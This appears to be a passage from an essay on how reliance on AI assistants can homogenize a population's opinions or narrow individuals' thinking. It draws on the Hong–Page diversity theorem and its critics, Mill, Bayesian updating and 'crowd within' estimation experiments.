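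In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that Hong and Page's theorem, which says diverse groups can outperform groups of the best problem solvers, is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem needs the extra assumption that no two solutions are equally good, since otherwise a solver could change a solution without improving it.

To show why the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson takes a pool of six solvers and picks 50 by rolling a die 50 times. This group almost certainly contains all six solvers, who together always reach the best solution. Thompson then rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the 50 best solvers, almost certainly 50 copies of the single best one, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem compares the entire pool with many copies of one member, so it doesn't apply to an employer choosing among different people.

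Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, but groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group, so diversity may not explain the random group's success. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. The theorem has also influenced arguments for democracy. Romaniega (2023) calls the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of it invalid and unsound.

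Because of these criticisms, the theorem can't serve as a general argument for diversity. But the trivial fact behind it, that 50 copies of one solver do no better than one copy, is still relevant to assistants. A company whose 50 employees all submit the same assistant's first answer comes close to having 50 copies. The comparison no longer holds if the employees add their own knowledge or reject weak suggestions.

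### What the averages leave out

Besides averaging a second possibility with the first, people use it to notice that they may be wrong, to understand why someone disagrees and to change their minds. The two-level formula leaves out these other uses. It treats the variety in one person's thinking only as noise, which a large group doesn't need.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who knows only their own side of a case "knows little of that". Even a person with a correct opinion and good reasons for it has no ground for preferring it if they can't answer the reasons on the other side, or don't know what those reasons are. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not only from teachers who reject them.

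An assistant can summarize the other side in seconds, but it may give the polite summary that Mill distrusted. It can also argue back, as the chatbot did in Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues' experiment. Mill's argument is still a reason to worry about homogenization as well as narrowing, because if everybody comes to agree, nobody will be left who believes the other side.

Bayes' rule shows why it matters whether someone considers a possibility at all. Suppose Carla is certain that closing the main street would hurt local shops, while Dev thinks there is a 5% chance it would help them. The council tries a closure, and each month's sales figures are four times as likely if the closure helps as if it hurts.

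Dev starts with odds of 5 to 95 that the closure helps, and he multiplies them by 4 each month. After three months they are 320 to 95, so he now thinks there is a 77% chance that it helps. Carla's odds started at zero, so they stay at zero whatever number she multiplies them by.

In a town of people like Carla, if half were certain that the closure would help and half were certain that it would hurt, the between-person variance would be as large as possible, but nobody would learn anything from the trial. In a town where everybody started with Dev's 5%, opinions would be identical, yet everybody would learn from the trial.

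This comparison holds only if the right answer is among those everyone considers. Suppose a one-way street would work better than a closure, but the assistant never mentions it and no resident thinks of it independently. However open-minded the residents are, they won't discover that option from sales figures collected during a closure. A single resident with an unusual idea would be valuable, if others were willing to listen.

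Closed-minded people can also sometimes learn as a group. Companies that bet on a bad idea go out of business, and scientists who reject a good theory eventually retire. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists people's reluctance to change what they are doing as one of the mechanisms that can improve a group's solutions. Du Toit's persistence helped geology, but continental drift won acceptance only because other geologists could eventually change their minds.

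### The crowd within

Psychologists have measured one benefit of considering more than one possibility. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, then unexpectedly asked the same questions again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Steegen et al. (2014), introducing their own replication, describe this as a "wisdom of the crowds" effect within a single person. An immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

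The benefit of averaging guesses is well established, but the benefit of waiting between them is less certain. Van Dolder and van den Assem note that a preregistered replication did not find a benefit from waiting. In their casino data, averaging two guesses made at the same moment reduced squared error by 16% to 18%, and averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. But visitors chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't.

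People can also try to disagree with themselves. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Some students then guessed again. Others assumed their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, and made a second estimate based on those reasons. The researchers averaged each student's two estimates and compared the average with the first estimate.

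| What they averaged with the first estimate | Reduction in error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A second guess | 0.3 |
| A second estimate after arguing against the first | 4.1 |
| Another student's estimate | 7.1 |

Arguing against their own first estimates made 36 of 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate. Errors cancel when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, and this happened more often when students argued against themselves than when they just guessed again.

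The extra benefit may not be robust. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found no advantage over guessing again. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig defend their measure but accept that the result depends on the choice of measure.

These experiments show that one person's range of ideas has some value, but another person's estimate was worth more in all of them. If averaging were the only reason to consider alternatives, the crowd-within results would suggest that homogenization is worse. The stronger argument against narrowing is that people who can't imagine being wrong may not ask anyone else or listen to the answer.

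### Estimates, discoveries and values

For estimates pooled from many people, homogenization is usually the more serious loss if the shared source is wrong. In a small group, narrowing matters more. With the numbers from the earlier formula, a committee of three has an expected squared error of 37 if each member averages ten estimates and 49 if each makes only one. When a patient must choose a treatment alone, nobody else's judgment can make up for what she fails to consider.

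It is hard to know in advance whether a shared source is right, and even an assistant that is more accurate than most of its users can cause them all to be wrong at once. Suppose 100 people answer yes-or-no questions alone, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority vote will almost never be wrong. Now suppose they all copy an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time. Each person makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the majority vote is now wrong on one question in 50, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

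Whether that is a good exchange depends on the question. If each person mostly acts on their own answer, as when fixing a tap, the assistant prevents many mistakes, and its occasional failures are limited to that kind of task. If the answers feed into one large decision, such as how to respond to an epidemic, a single shared error could outweigh many small gains. Convergence is a clear gain when it replaces a widespread misconception, as in the bicycle example, or when people learn a fact they all lacked, as seems to have happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

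Homogenization is especially harmful early in research, when several approaches still deserve attention. Narrow thinking in individual researchers does less harm if they pursue different approaches, but reviewers and funders need to be able to judge more than one. Otherwise the community can fail to recognize the right theory even when someone has found it.

Disputes about values are different because there is no agreed truth against which to measure error. Averaging the residents' opinions doesn't tell the council what it should do. Differences between people can still carry information, though. Farid might want cars on the main street because his mother uses a wheelchair and needs him to drop her at the pharmacy door. If an assistant persuades him to support the average view, the council may never hear about her need for access.

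Yet the council also has to find a plan that people with different needs can accept, which requires residents to understand one another's reasons. People with different jobs, incomes and families will probably go on disagreeing about some things even if they all use the same assistant. If so, narrowing may be the greater danger in politics, because people may lose the ability to deal with their disagreements. This conclusion rests on a judgement about how democracies work rather than on a theorem.

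### Noticing and undoing the loss

People can miss either loss, but they are more likely to notice that their own thinking has narrowed. Someone who considers only one side of an issue will hear objections as long as friends, colleagues or opponents still disagree. When a population converges, those objections become rarer, and the agreement can seem like confirmation. The Zurich students became more confident as their estimates converged, although the group's average had not clearly improved.

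One person can also reverse narrowing alone, by reading an opponent's argument or looking for reasons why her first answer might be wrong. Restoring differences across a population takes many people, and few have a reason to go first. In the van example, if Dev ignored the assistant and went back to his own estimate of 44, his error would double from 3 to 6. The group's average would also get worse, from 47 to 46.25, unless someone whose original estimate was too high also went back to it. If developers trained later assistants on the converged answers, lock-in could make the differences even harder to restore.

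Outside evidence can sometimes correct a homogenized population quickly. If the council counted the vans and published the total of 50, all four residents could correct their estimates the same day, but only if they were still willing to consider that they and the assistant they all consulted might be wrong.
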